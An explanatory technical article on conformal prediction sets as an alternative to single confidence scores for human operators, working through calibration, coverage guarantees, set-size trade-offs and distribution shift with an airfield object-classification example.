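# Conformal prediction sets as an alternative to single confidence scores for operators

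## Confidence scores and prediction sets as two ways to show a model's uncertainty

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a radar track, and gives it a label from a fixed list. The usual display shows one label with a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 meant to give the chance that the label is right. A prediction set instead lists every label that is still plausible given the classifier's output. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for producing these sets. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the right label, say 90% of the time, and the method picks the labels accordingly.

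The difference between confidence scores and prediction sets matters when an operator has to act on the output. The operator is the person who sees the model's output and makes or approves the decision. Suppose a model uses sensor data to classify objects in the sky near an airfield, and it scores a small object 0.48 for drone, 0.31 for bird, 0.16 for helicopter and 0.05 for balloon, the only four labels it has. The operator could see these results in several forms, and the form may change what the operator does next.

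### Where the scores come from

The last layer of a neural network gives each label a raw number, a logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

score of label i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

Logits of 2.26, 1.82, 1.16 and 0 would produce the four scores in the airfield example. Their exponentials are about 9.6, 6.2, 3.2 and 1, which add up to 20, and dividing each by 20 gives the scores.

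Softmax scores look like probabilities, but the normalising step does not ensure that they match how often the model is right, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Scores that do match are called calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. The same must hold at every other score. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

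Guo and colleagues found calibration errors between 4% and 10% for most of the networks and datasets they tried. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes reached 16.5%, with scores well above its accuracy. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which penalises a network for giving the right label a low score. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the loss by pushing its scores closer to 1. During part of one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% even though the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by the loss on the test images.

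They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax step. The designer fits T on labelled cases held out of training. With T = 2, the airfield scores become drone 0.37, bird 0.30, helicopter 0.21 and balloon 0.12. The order stays the same, so the model still picks drone, but with less confidence. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

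Recent neural networks can be underconfident, so the common claim that neural networks are overconfident no longer holds as a general rule. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones and found the recent ones underconfident on familiar kinds of image. One of them, ConvNeXt, correctly labelled 86.2% of its test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but had a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016. On four sets of medical images, the ranking of models followed their architecture rather than their generation, so results from web photographs were a poor guide. When images were severely corrupted, recalibration made one recent model's calibration worse. A raw score of 0.48 on the operator's screen might therefore correspond to a real drone 35% of the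 time or 60% of the time, and the only way to find out is to check the scores against labelled cases from that sensor.

The definition that Guo and colleagues use covers only the top label, so a model can satisfy it even if its score of 0.16 for helicopter is badly wrong. An operator who worries about helicopters needs the stricter definition that Hullman and colleagues use, which applies to the score of every label.

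### Three displays of one object

The operator's screen could show the top label with its score, the three highest-scoring labels, or a prediction set with a stated coverage of 90%. The table shows all three for the object above and for a second object that is easy for the model to classify, with a score of 0.97 for drone.

| Display | Ambiguous object | Easy object |
|---|---|---|
| Label and score | drone, 48% | drone, 97% |
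| Top-3 list | drone, bird, helicopter | drone, bird, helicopter |
| Prediction set, 90% coverage | {drone, bird, helicopter} | {drone} |

"Drone, 48%" is compact, and if the score is calibrated, the operator knows that calls like this one are wrong about half the time. But it doesn't show what else the object might be. The other 52% could belong almost entirely to birds, or a good part of it to a helicopter with people on board, and the screen would look the same. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a medical example: even if a stomach ache is the most likely diagnosis, it is at least as important for the doctor to know whether stomach cancer is still possible.

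A top-k list, such as a top-3 list, shows the k labels with the highest scores. It supplies alternatives, but k is the same for every case, so a top-3 list gives an easy object three labels when it needs only one. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) observe in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that such lists offer alternatives without quantifying uncertainty. The designer also cannot set the miss rate in advance, and can only choose k and then measure how often the list contains the correct label.

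For the ambiguous object, the top-3 list and the prediction set hold the same three labels. An operator who saw only this case would learn little more from the set than from the list. Over many cases, the set is more informative because its size varies, while the list always has three labels. When the set has only one label (a singleton), the operator can see that the case was easy for the model. Cresswell and colleagues tuned the two displays to nearly the same coverage on photographs of 20 kinds of everyday object. The top-3 lists contained the right label for 95.0% of the images and the conformal sets for 94.1%, but the sets averaged only 1.68 labels.

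The drawback of a plain prediction set, as Hullman and colleagues stress, is that it gives no measure of how credible each label is. A model may score a drone as three times as likely as a helicopter, but the set lists the two as equals. Designers can order the labels or print a score next to each, and many displays probably should do one or the other, though Cresswell and colleagues withheld both from their participants. But printing the scores reintroduces the calibration problem.

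With four labels, one could also show all four scores, but this works less well with a thousand labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the scores of unlikely classes were so noisy that their order was mostly random.

### Coverage, error rate and exchangeability

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. The error rate α is the share of misses the designer accepts, so α = 0.1 means a target coverage of 90%. A higher coverage target makes the sets larger. At α = 0.01 the balloon would probably return to the airfield set, and at α = 0.3 the helicopter might drop out.

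Conformal prediction gets its 90% coverage from a calibration set, which is a group of labelled cases kept out of training. The method uses these cases to find how low the score cut-off must be for the sets to include enough of the true labels. The coverage holds even when the model's scores are badly off, though the sets may then be too long to be of much use. Adding up the scores doesn't give the same guarantee, so although drone, bird and helicopter sum to 0.95, that total doesn't mean 95% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried adding labels from the highest score down until the total passed the target, and the resulting sets fell short of the promised coverage because the scores were wrong.

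This coverage is marginal, meaning it is an average over all cases. For example, if 80% of the objects near the airfield are easy and the sets cover 97.5% of those, but cover only 60% of the remaining 20%, seen at dusk, the average is exactly 90%. The guarantee holds even though the operator's set omits the true label four times in ten at dusk. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. People make the same mistake with 95% confidence intervals when they think the 95% applies to the one interval in front of them.

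A calibrated score and the 90% shown beside a prediction set are both averages, but the score covers a narrower group. A calibrated score of 0.48 describes the cases that received that score, whereas the 90% describes every case the system handles. The 90% therefore stays the same for every object, and only the length of the set varies.

Neither calibration nor coverage makes an output informative. A model that is right 80% of the time could print "80%" next to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. A prediction set that always contained all four labels would have full coverage.

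The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. This condition is weaker than the usual assumption that all cases are independent draws from one source. Exchangeability fails if the designer collected the calibration cases in summer and the operator works in winter, or if someone starts flying a kind of drone that the calibration cases did not include.

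Like prediction sets, temperature scaling relies on familiar data, since Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and the later ones come from the same distribution. But according to Angelopoulos and colleagues, prediction sets have a formal guarantee that recalibrated scores lack, and it holds for any model and for a limited number of calibration cases.

### From support-vector machines to neural networks

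Conformal prediction began as a way to attach a confidence to a single label. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998) worked with two classes and used support-vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between the classes depends on a small number of the examples, called support vectors. For each new object, the method tries both labels and counts the support vectors under each. Suppose the labels are "2" and "7", and when the new object is labelled "7", only 8% of the examples are support vectors and the new object is one of them. Then either "7" is wrong or an event with an 8% chance has occurred, so the method predicts "2" with 92% confidence. Gammerman and colleagues note that the argument needs only exchangeability.

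The researchers tested their method on 100 handwritten digits, all twos or sevens. It made five errors and an ordinary support-vector machine made one, so they kept the support-vector machine's label and attached the confidence from their own method to it.

A 1999 version of the method replaced the count of support vectors with a p-value for each label. The p-value is the share of examples that fit at least as badly as the new object does with that label. In *Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Papadopoulos describes two ways to use these p-values. The program can output the best label with a confidence, equal to one minus the second-largest p-value, or it can output every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level. Both outputs come from the same p-values, so the system's designer can choose which one the operator sees.

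Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gathered the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" while they were writing it, on 1 December 2003 according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022).

The original conformal method was too slow for neural networks because it retrained the model for every new object and every candidate label. In 2002 Papadopoulos and co-workers introduced a version that trains the model once and sets aside data for calibration, and in 2007 they applied it to neural networks. Angelopoulos and colleagues later applied it to large image networks on ImageNet. With one network and a target of 90%, an existing conformal method produced sets of 19 labels on average, while their variant averaged 2. Both methods had the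 same guarantee, but few operators would find a set of 19 labels useful.

A proof of coverage doesn't show how well an operator will decide using the prediction set. The operator at the airfield must either treat the object as a drone or not. Cresswell and colleagues consider this the main drawback of prediction sets, because most decisions call for one option and a set may offer several. With calibrated probabilities, the operator can weigh the chance of each mistake against the harm it would do. With a set, Hullman and colleagues argue, the operator has to find some strategy for choosing among the members. However, the set tells the operator that the object might be a helicopter, which a single score of "drone, 48%" would not. Evidence is needed to show whether this benefit outweighs the loss of the probabilities, and so whether operators decide better with a set than with a score.

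## How a conformal prediction set is built and what its guarantee says

According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the most widely used form of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction, which trains the model only once. The calculation takes a few lines of code, and the proof takes about a paragraph. Working through both is the quickest way to see what the 90% on an operator's screen refers to.

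### A set built from 19 calibration cases

The method starts from a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a label fits an input. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax score:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y|x)

Here x is the input, y is a label, and p(y|x) is the model's softmax score for that label. A label with a softmax score of 0.92 has a nonconformity score of 0.08, which means the label fits the input well. The designer then takes three steps.

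1. Run the trained model on the n calibration cases and compute the nonconformity score of each case's true label.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For each new object, compute the nonconformity score of every possible label and show the labels at or below the threshold.

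Suppose the designer at the airfield has 19 labelled objects and accepts an error rate of α = 0.1. The threshold is then the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18. If that score is 0.85, a label stays in the set when its softmax score is at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

The ambiguous object has softmax scores of 0.48 for drone, 0.31 for bird, 0.16 for helicopter and 0.05 for balloon. Its nonconformity scores are 0.52, 0.69, 0.84 and 0.95, so the operator sees {drone, bird, helicopter}. Helicopter is within the threshold by 0.01. A second object has a softmax score of 0.92 for drone, which leaves 0.08 for the other three labels together, so the operator sees the singleton {drone}.

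### Why the set contains the true label 90% of the time

The new object's true label also has a nonconformity score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new object is exchangeable with the calibration cases, this score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions when sorted together with the 19 calibration scores (ignoring ties).

The true label is in the set if its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. In that case, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it is in one of the first 18 of 20 positions. The chance of that is 18/20, or 90%.

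For any n, the same argument gives a coverage of ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because the numerator is rounded up. Ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target, that upper limit is 95% with 19 calibration cases and 90.1% with 999.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the calibration cases. For a 90% set with 10 calibration cases, using n instead would make the threshold the ninth smallest score, which gives a coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. Using n + 1 makes it the tenth smallest, which gives 10/11, or 91%. With only eight cases, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so Hullman and colleagues set it to infinity and the set contains every label. A designer therefore needs at least nine calibration cases before a 90% set can exclude any label, and at least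 99 for a 99% set.

The proof does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. At the airfield, each label would then pass the threshold about 90% of the time, whatever the object was. The sets would be random selections averaging 3.6 of the four labels, and they would still contain the true label 90% of the time.

The proof depends on where the calibration cases come from. The designer cannot reuse the training cases, because the model has already fitted them, so their scores tend to be lower than those of new objects. The ranking argument also fails if new objects differ systematically from the calibration cases, as they do under distribution shift.

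### How the choice of score changes the sets

The proof works for any nonconformity score fixed before calibration, so designers can pick one that gives useful sets. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) provides a good argument for the plain softmax version. It proves that if the model's probabilities are correct, keeping every label whose probability is above a single cut-off gives the smallest average set for a given coverage.

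Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, argue that using the same cut-off for easy and hard objects makes coverage uneven, even if the probabilities are perfect. In a simulation with ten classes, they supplied the true probabilities, and coverage with the single cut-off still fell well short of 90% in the worst-covered part of the data.

Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), ranks the labels from highest to lowest softmax score and gives each label the sum of its own score and all those above it. For the ambiguous object, these totals are 0.48, 0.79, 0.95 and 1.00. Stopping at a total of 0.90 would not guarantee 90% coverage, so APS uses the calibration set to find the threshold, which might be 0.93. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates give, the set includes every label up to and including the one whose total reaches the threshold,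 so the ambiguous object keeps its three labels. The object with 0.92 for drone is just below the threshold, so it gets a second label, whereas the plain score gave it only one.

With a thousand classes, APS sets can become very long, because the method has to add up many tiny, noisy scores to reach the required total. Angelopoulos and colleagues made the sets much shorter by penalizing labels far down the ranking, a method called regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS). With a penalty of 0.01 per place after the fifth, for example, the sixth label's total rises by 0.01 and the seventh's by 0.02, so fewer low-ranked labels enter the set. They proved that a heavily penalized RAPS set never holds more labels than the shortest top-k list that reaches the target coverage on the calibration set.

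On ImageNet, with a 90% target and the ResNet-152 network, the plain softmax score gave even smaller sets than RAPS, averaging 1.76 labels against 2.1. But average size doesn't show how the misses are spread. The table groups 20,000 test images by where the network ranked the true label, and gives each group's coverage, with the average number of labels in brackets. The RAPS column uses the penalty of 0.01 per place in the ranking.

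| Place of the true label | Images | Plain score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100% (1.5) | 95% (5.2) | 96% (2.5) |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 81% (2.6) | 78% (15.7) | 80% (6.0) |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 23% (3.0) | 68% (31.7) | 70% (9.7) |
| 7 to 10 | 334 | 0% (2.9) | 63% (41.0) | 60% (11.6) |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 0% (2.7) | 55% (57.8) | 26% (14.7) |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 0% (2.4) | 23% (96.7) | 0% (19.1) |

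This is partly because a set of three labels cannot contain the label ranked seventh. APS includes such labels more often, but only by showing about 40 labels at a time. An operator who can consider three labels but not 40 would probably be better off with the plain score or RAPS, provided someone has checked for which objects the sets omit the correct label.

Average set size may also be the wrong thing to minimise for an operator. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) balances it against the number of sets with only one label, on the view that a single label is often the most desirable output.

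### How a set can come out empty

At the airfield, the plain score can never produce an empty set, because the best of the four labels always scores at least 0.25 and a label needs only 0.15 to be included. But suppose a better model is right 97% of the time and the designer keeps the 90% target. With enough calibration cases, coverage will be close to 90%, so the sets will miss the true label in about 10% of cases, though the top label is wrong in only 3%. In the other 7% or so, the top label is correct but left out, and since no other label scores higher, the set is empty.

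Sadinle and colleagues take empty sets of this kind as a sign that the designer could set a higher coverage target. They also connect empty sets with anomalies, which are objects that fit none of the classes. To remove empty sets, they suggest either filling each one with an ordinary classifier's answer or lowering the cut-offs step by step until none remain. They prefer the second remedy when detecting ambiguous objects matters, because it can put several labels into a set that was empty. Neither remedy can reduce coverage, so there is little reason to show an operator an empty set.

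APS produces empty sets for a different reason. The original version, by Romano and colleagues, sometimes drops the last label at random so that coverage hits the target exactly instead of overshooting it. If the model assigns 0.97 to drone and the required total is 0.93, the first label overshoots by 0.04. The method then drops that label with probability 0.04/0.97, about 4%, which leaves the set empty. The version from Angelopoulos and Bates always keeps the last label.

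An empty set, which an operator would see as a blank screen, could therefore mean opposite things depending on the score. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning an object unlike the training data, and a set with both of two possible labels as a sign of ambiguity. This reading is reasonable for the plain score, which gives an empty set only if no label scores well. With randomised APS, only an object with a confident top label can produce an empty set, so an operator who had learned to read a blank screen as "unfamiliar" would be misled.

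### How much coverage depends on the calibration sample

The 90% in the proof is an average over random draws of both the new object and the calibration objects. An operator meets many new objects but usually works with a single calibration set. If the 19 calibration objects happened to be easy, their low nonconformity scores will make the threshold too strict, and the sets will leave out the correct label too often until someone recalibrates.

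In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calculated the size of this effect. The result is easiest to see if each nonconformity score is replaced by the share of all cases that score lower. If the scores are continuous and the cases are independent, the 19 calibration scores become 19 points drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the finished system is the position of the 18th point. That position follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in five would give coverage below 85%, and about one in twelve below 80%.

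With 999 calibration cases, coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, and its standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend about 1,000 cases, enough to typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%.

Many users would struggle to collect a calibration set that large. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with a calibration set of any size. The claim is true on average over many calibration sets, but a clinic typically calibrates once and then uses the system on many patients, so errors from an unrepresentative calibration set don't average out.

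They tested this on images of colon tissue with nine tissue types, two of them associated with cancer, and a 90% target. With 10 calibration images, average coverage over many calibration sets was above 90%, as the theorem requires, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. This is close to what Vovk's result predicts. With 10 images the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and the chance that all ten scores fall below the 85th percentile is 0.85 to the tenth power, or 19.7%. With 200 images the shortfall disappeared. The experiment therefore agrees with the theory, and the criticism is of how people quote it.

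A designer can allow for an unlucky calibration set by setting the coverage target above the level they need. For any number of calibration cases, Vovk's formula gives the chance that coverage will fall below a chosen level. With 200 cases and a target of 92.5%, the chance that coverage will fall below 90% is less than 10%. Kladny and colleagues consider such guarantees useful only with very large calibration sets, which seems too pessimistic if the operator can accept slightly larger prediction sets. But 19 cases are too few, because even with the largest of the 19 scores as the threshold, coverage would fall below 90% for 13.5% of calibration sets. It takes 22 cases to bring that below 10%.

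Another option is to use every case for both training and calibration. Romano and colleagues describe methods that do this by training several models, each of which leaves out some of the cases. These methods require more computing and have a weaker proven guarantee. For α = 0.1, the version that leaves out one case at a time has a proven coverage of only 80%, though its coverage in their experiments was typically 90% or more.

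### Day and night at the airfield

With a large calibration set, coverage hardly depends on which examples were drawn, but it is still marginal and can be low for some kinds of objects, like those seen at dusk in the earlier example. Suppose 80% of objects arrive in daylight, with 95% coverage, and 20% at night, with 70% coverage. Average coverage is again 90%, but of every 1,000 objects, the sets miss 40 by day and 60 by night, so an operator on the night shift handles a fifth of the objects but sees most of the misses.

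This can happen even when the model is trained and calibrated correctly. The threshold only has to reach the target coverage across day and night images combined. Night images are noisier, so their true labels score below the 0.15 threshold more often, which leaves coverage below the target at night and above it by day.

In the worst case, every miss falls at night. The 10% of objects that the sets miss would then make up half of the night objects, so the theorem guarantees only 50% coverage at night. For any group that makes up less than a tenth of the cases, it guarantees nothing. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Each patient wants to know about their own case, so a good average over all patients does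 not reassure them.

Designers can at least measure the problem by computing coverage separately for each group on labelled data and reporting the lowest figure, as Angelopoulos and Bates suggest. At the airfield, that figure would be 70%. This requires someone to think of the right groups in advance.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each object separately, so the set for any given image or radar track would have at least a 90% chance of containing the true label. This is the strictest form of conditional coverage. Building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data.

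The result applies to inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly, such as most photographs and sensor readings. For almost every such input, a method with this guarantee must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. At 90%, the expected set size is at least 3.6 labels out of four, or 900 out of a thousand. This is no better than using the random noise scores above, which did not depend on the object.

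The reason is that the calibration data contain no other case exactly like the new one. Suppose every object in a tiny region around this image were a helicopter, and everything else stayed the same. If the region is small enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the designer cannot tell this world from the ordinary one. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both worlds must therefore include helicopter about 90% of the time in the ordinary world too. The same argument applies to every other label.

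Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could achieve a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least some minimum share of the population, say 10%. A crude way to get 95% coverage in each of these groups is to use sets with 99.5% coverage overall. If the sets miss only 0.5% of all cases, they can miss at most 5% of the cases in any group that large. Barber and colleagues proved that, for predictions of a number such as blood pressure, no method does essentially better. The intervals have to be about as wide as those of a 99.5% method, which will often be too wide to use.

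Both results rule out guarantees for all distributions and all inputs or subgroups. They still allow methods that come close in practice, as APS tries to, and guarantees for a limited list of groups. Barber and colleagues show how to guarantee coverage for restricted families of groups, such as patients who resemble one another, though the prediction sets grow longer as the family becomes more complex. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several later, weaker definitions that partly avoid the impossibility result.

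### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to calibrate separately on each one. At the airfield, the designer would compute one threshold from the daytime calibration cases and another from the night-time cases, then apply the one that matches the time of day. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles. The rank argument then holds within each group, and Vovk proved that the error rate in each group is at most α.

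Night coverage would rise from 70% to 90%, but daytime coverage could fall from 95% to about 90%. Of every 1,000 objects, the sets would miss about 80 by day and 20 by night, so the total would stay at 100. The night operator would see a third as many misses as before, and the day operator about twice as many. If that is unacceptable, the designer can keep daytime coverage at 95% by setting a stricter target, but the sets would be longer.

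Equalizing coverage across groups also tends to make set sizes less equal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that for a fixed model and score, the only way to raise coverage for a hard group is to add labels to its sets, while the easy group's sets shrink. In the paper's trials with people, equal coverage also made the gains in accuracy less equal across groups.

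Splitting the calibration data also leaves fewer cases for each group. If the designer has 1,000 calibration cases, about 200 will be from the night, and the standard deviation of night coverage will be about 2 percentage points instead of 1. Splitting those 200 further by weather and sensor into ten groups would leave 20 cases in each, with a standard deviation of more than 6 points. Splitting too finely therefore replaces a known unfairness between groups with random errors in each one. There is still no guarantee for foggy nights specifically unless they are one of the groups.

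The groups can also be the true labels. This matters for rare classes. If fewer than one object in ten is a helicopter, the sets can miss every helicopter and still meet a 90% target for all objects. Sadinle and colleagues give a two-class example in which one class makes up 95% of the cases, and coverage of the smaller class can be very low while overall coverage looks fine.

To prevent this, the designer gives each label its own threshold, computed only from calibration cases that truly have that label. The method tests each candidate label against its own threshold, so the operator does not need to know the true label. When the object is a helicopter, the set then has at least a 90% chance of including "helicopter". The designer can also choose a smaller error rate for helicopters than for birds, as Vovk suggests for spam filters, where losing a real email does more harm than letting spam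 through.

However, the counting rule from the proof now applies to each label separately. If the calibration set contains fewer than nine helicopters, the threshold for helicopter at 90% coverage is infinite, and every prediction set will include "helicopter". A finite threshold at 99% coverage requires at least 99 helicopters.

### What the 90% says about one set on the screen

The chance that a particular set on the screen contains the true label can be quite different from 90%. For example, a set with all four labels is certain to contain the true one, provided the object belongs to one of the four classes, and an empty set is certain not to. A system with 90% coverage can produce both sets, and could display "90%" next to each.

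The singletons are where this matters most, because an operator is likely to act on them without further checks. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues analyse the case of two labels, say drone and bird. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so all remaining errors fall on the singletons. Their error rate is

(α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

If half of the sets are singletons, none are empty and α is 0.1, then 20% of the singletons are wrong. An operator who reads "drone, 90% coverage" as a 90% chance of a drone would expect half as many errors as occur. Several papers reportedly used incorrect formulas for this rate, so even specialists can get it wrong.

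With more labels, sets of intermediate size can also miss the true label too often, and how coverage varies with set size depends on the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped their ImageNet results by set size. With APS, sets with at most one label contained the true label for 88% of their images, while sets with more than 100 labels did so for 97%. With RAPS and a penalty of 0.1 per place, the figure was 92% for sets with at most one label but only 71% for sets with 7 to 10 labels. These longer RAPS sets were less reliable, although an operator would naturally take a longer list as more cautious.

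Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that designers aim for the target coverage at every set size, and they tune the RAPS penalty to come closer to it. With ResNet-152, the largest gap between actual and target coverage in any size range was 3.9 percentage points for RAPS, 6.7 for APS and 15.6 for the plain score. The plain score produced the smallest sets, but the 90% figure described its individual sets least accurately.

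A display could show the coverage measured for sets of the same size as the one on screen, such as "One-label sets contained the correct label in 88% of test cases." This would be more useful to the operator than showing 90% every time, but it would require enough labelled cases for each set size, and the figure would still average over day and night.

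## What happens to coverage when new data differ from the calibration data

The proof of 90% coverage assumes that the score of a new object's true label is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. If new objects are harder to classify than the calibration objects, their true labels tend to have higher nonconformity scores, so the prediction set omits the true label more than 10% of the time. The basic method cannot correct for this because it computes the threshold only once.

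In the earlier airfield example, the sets covered 95% of daytime objects and 70% of night-time objects. Four in five objects arrived by day, so average coverage was 90%. If four in five arrive at night instead, coverage falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, and the sets miss 250 of every 1,000 objects instead of 100. The model and threshold are unchanged, so each image still produces the same set. The screen also still shows "90% coverage".

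Separate thresholds for day and night would have kept coverage at 90%, because if coverage is 90% in both groups, it is 90% for any mix of them. But this works only while the data within each group still resemble the calibration data, so it would not help if someone replaced the night camera.

### Kinds of change

| What changes | Example at the airfield | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | More objects arrive at night | What an object with a given image is likely to be |
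| Label frequencies (label shift) | Birds become common in the migration season | What each kind of object looks like |
| Link between input and label (concept shift) | A new drone produces the radar track of a large bird | Sometimes the mix of inputs |
| Independence of cases | Many video frames come from a few recordings | The source of the recordings |
| Inputs that someone has chosen | A pilot alters a drone until the model labels it a bird | Nothing the designer can rely on |

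Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse because the distributions of inputs and labels usually change together. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) define covariate shift as a change that leaves the probability of each label given the input the same, and label shift as one that leaves the distribution of inputs given the label the same. They consider label shift a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. During a pandemic, the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

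Concept shift is harder to notice. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patient records. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, the model's predictions for them will be wrong, even though the hospital may see patients of the same ages as before.

With video, coverage can fall short even if conditions don't change. Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 frames from only five recordings of equal length, and the frames in each recording are so alike that their true labels all get the same nonconformity score. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, which belongs to the worst-fitting recording. A sixth recording is equally likely to take any rank among the six, so the chance that its true label is within the threshold is 5/6, or 83%. The designer effectively has five calibration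 cases, and using one frame per recording makes the sample size reflect that. The misses also come in runs, because a set that omits "helicopter" in one frame will probably omit it in the next fifty.

An adversary can reduce coverage more than chance would. Someone who can try several alterations to a drone and keep the one that fools the model is selecting for a high nonconformity score on the true label, so that score's rank among the calibration scores is no longer random.

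### A limit on how much coverage can fall

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound on the loss of coverage that makes no assumption about the data:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + w̃₂d₂ + … + w̃ₙdₙ)

The distance dᵢ measures how much swapping the new case with calibration case i would change the probability distribution of the list of all n + 1 nonconformity scores. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. dᵢ is 0 if the data are exchangeable, because the swap then leaves the distribution unchanged, and 1 if one could always tell from the scores whether the cases had been swapped.

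The factor w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration case i. The designer gives each case a raw weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, without looking at the data, and then divides it by 1 plus the sum of all the raw weights, where the 1 stands for the new case. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every case a raw weight of 1, so its loss of coverage is at most roughly the average of the distances.

For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distribution of case i and the distribution of the new case. If that distance is 0.02 for every calibration case, coverage can fall by at most 4 percentage points, from 90% to 86%. Barber and colleagues suggest that this bound helps explain why conformal prediction often works on real data that are not quite exchangeable.

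For large shifts, the bound is too loose to be useful. When the share of night-time objects rises from 20% to 80%, the distance between the old and new mix is 0.6. A slightly sharper formula for independent cases, 2 × 0.6 − 0.6², gives a possible loss of 84 percentage points, which leaves a guarantee of only 6% coverage, although actual coverage in the example is 75%. Part of the reason is that 0.6 is the distance between the raw data, and the distance between the scores may be much smaller. If a new drone differs from the old ones only in colour and the model ignores colour, the distance between the images is large, but the scores and coverage are unchanged.

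The weights let the designer rely more on calibration cases that resemble the new one. If conditions drift over time, the most recent case could have a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. After an abrupt change k cases ago, coverage then falls by at most 0.99 to the power k. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 new calibration cases and 5 after 300, so the method needs a supply of recent labelled cases. Low weights also reduce the effective number of calibration cases. With weights that shrink by 1% per case, even a very long history is equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted cases, and if every weight were zero, the set would have to include every label.

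Barber and colleagues tested this on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, where the output is a numerical interval instead of a set of labels. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 85.2% of the true values, and weighting raised this to 89.0% by making the intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the records, ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time. They also used United States counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed in the rest of the country in 2020. Ordinary intervals contained the true change in only 74.3% of the other counties.

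The bound does not show whether coverage will rise or fall, and Barber and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance without further assumptions. If the new cases are easier than the old ones, for example, coverage rises and the sets are longer than they need to be.

### Reweighting for a known shift

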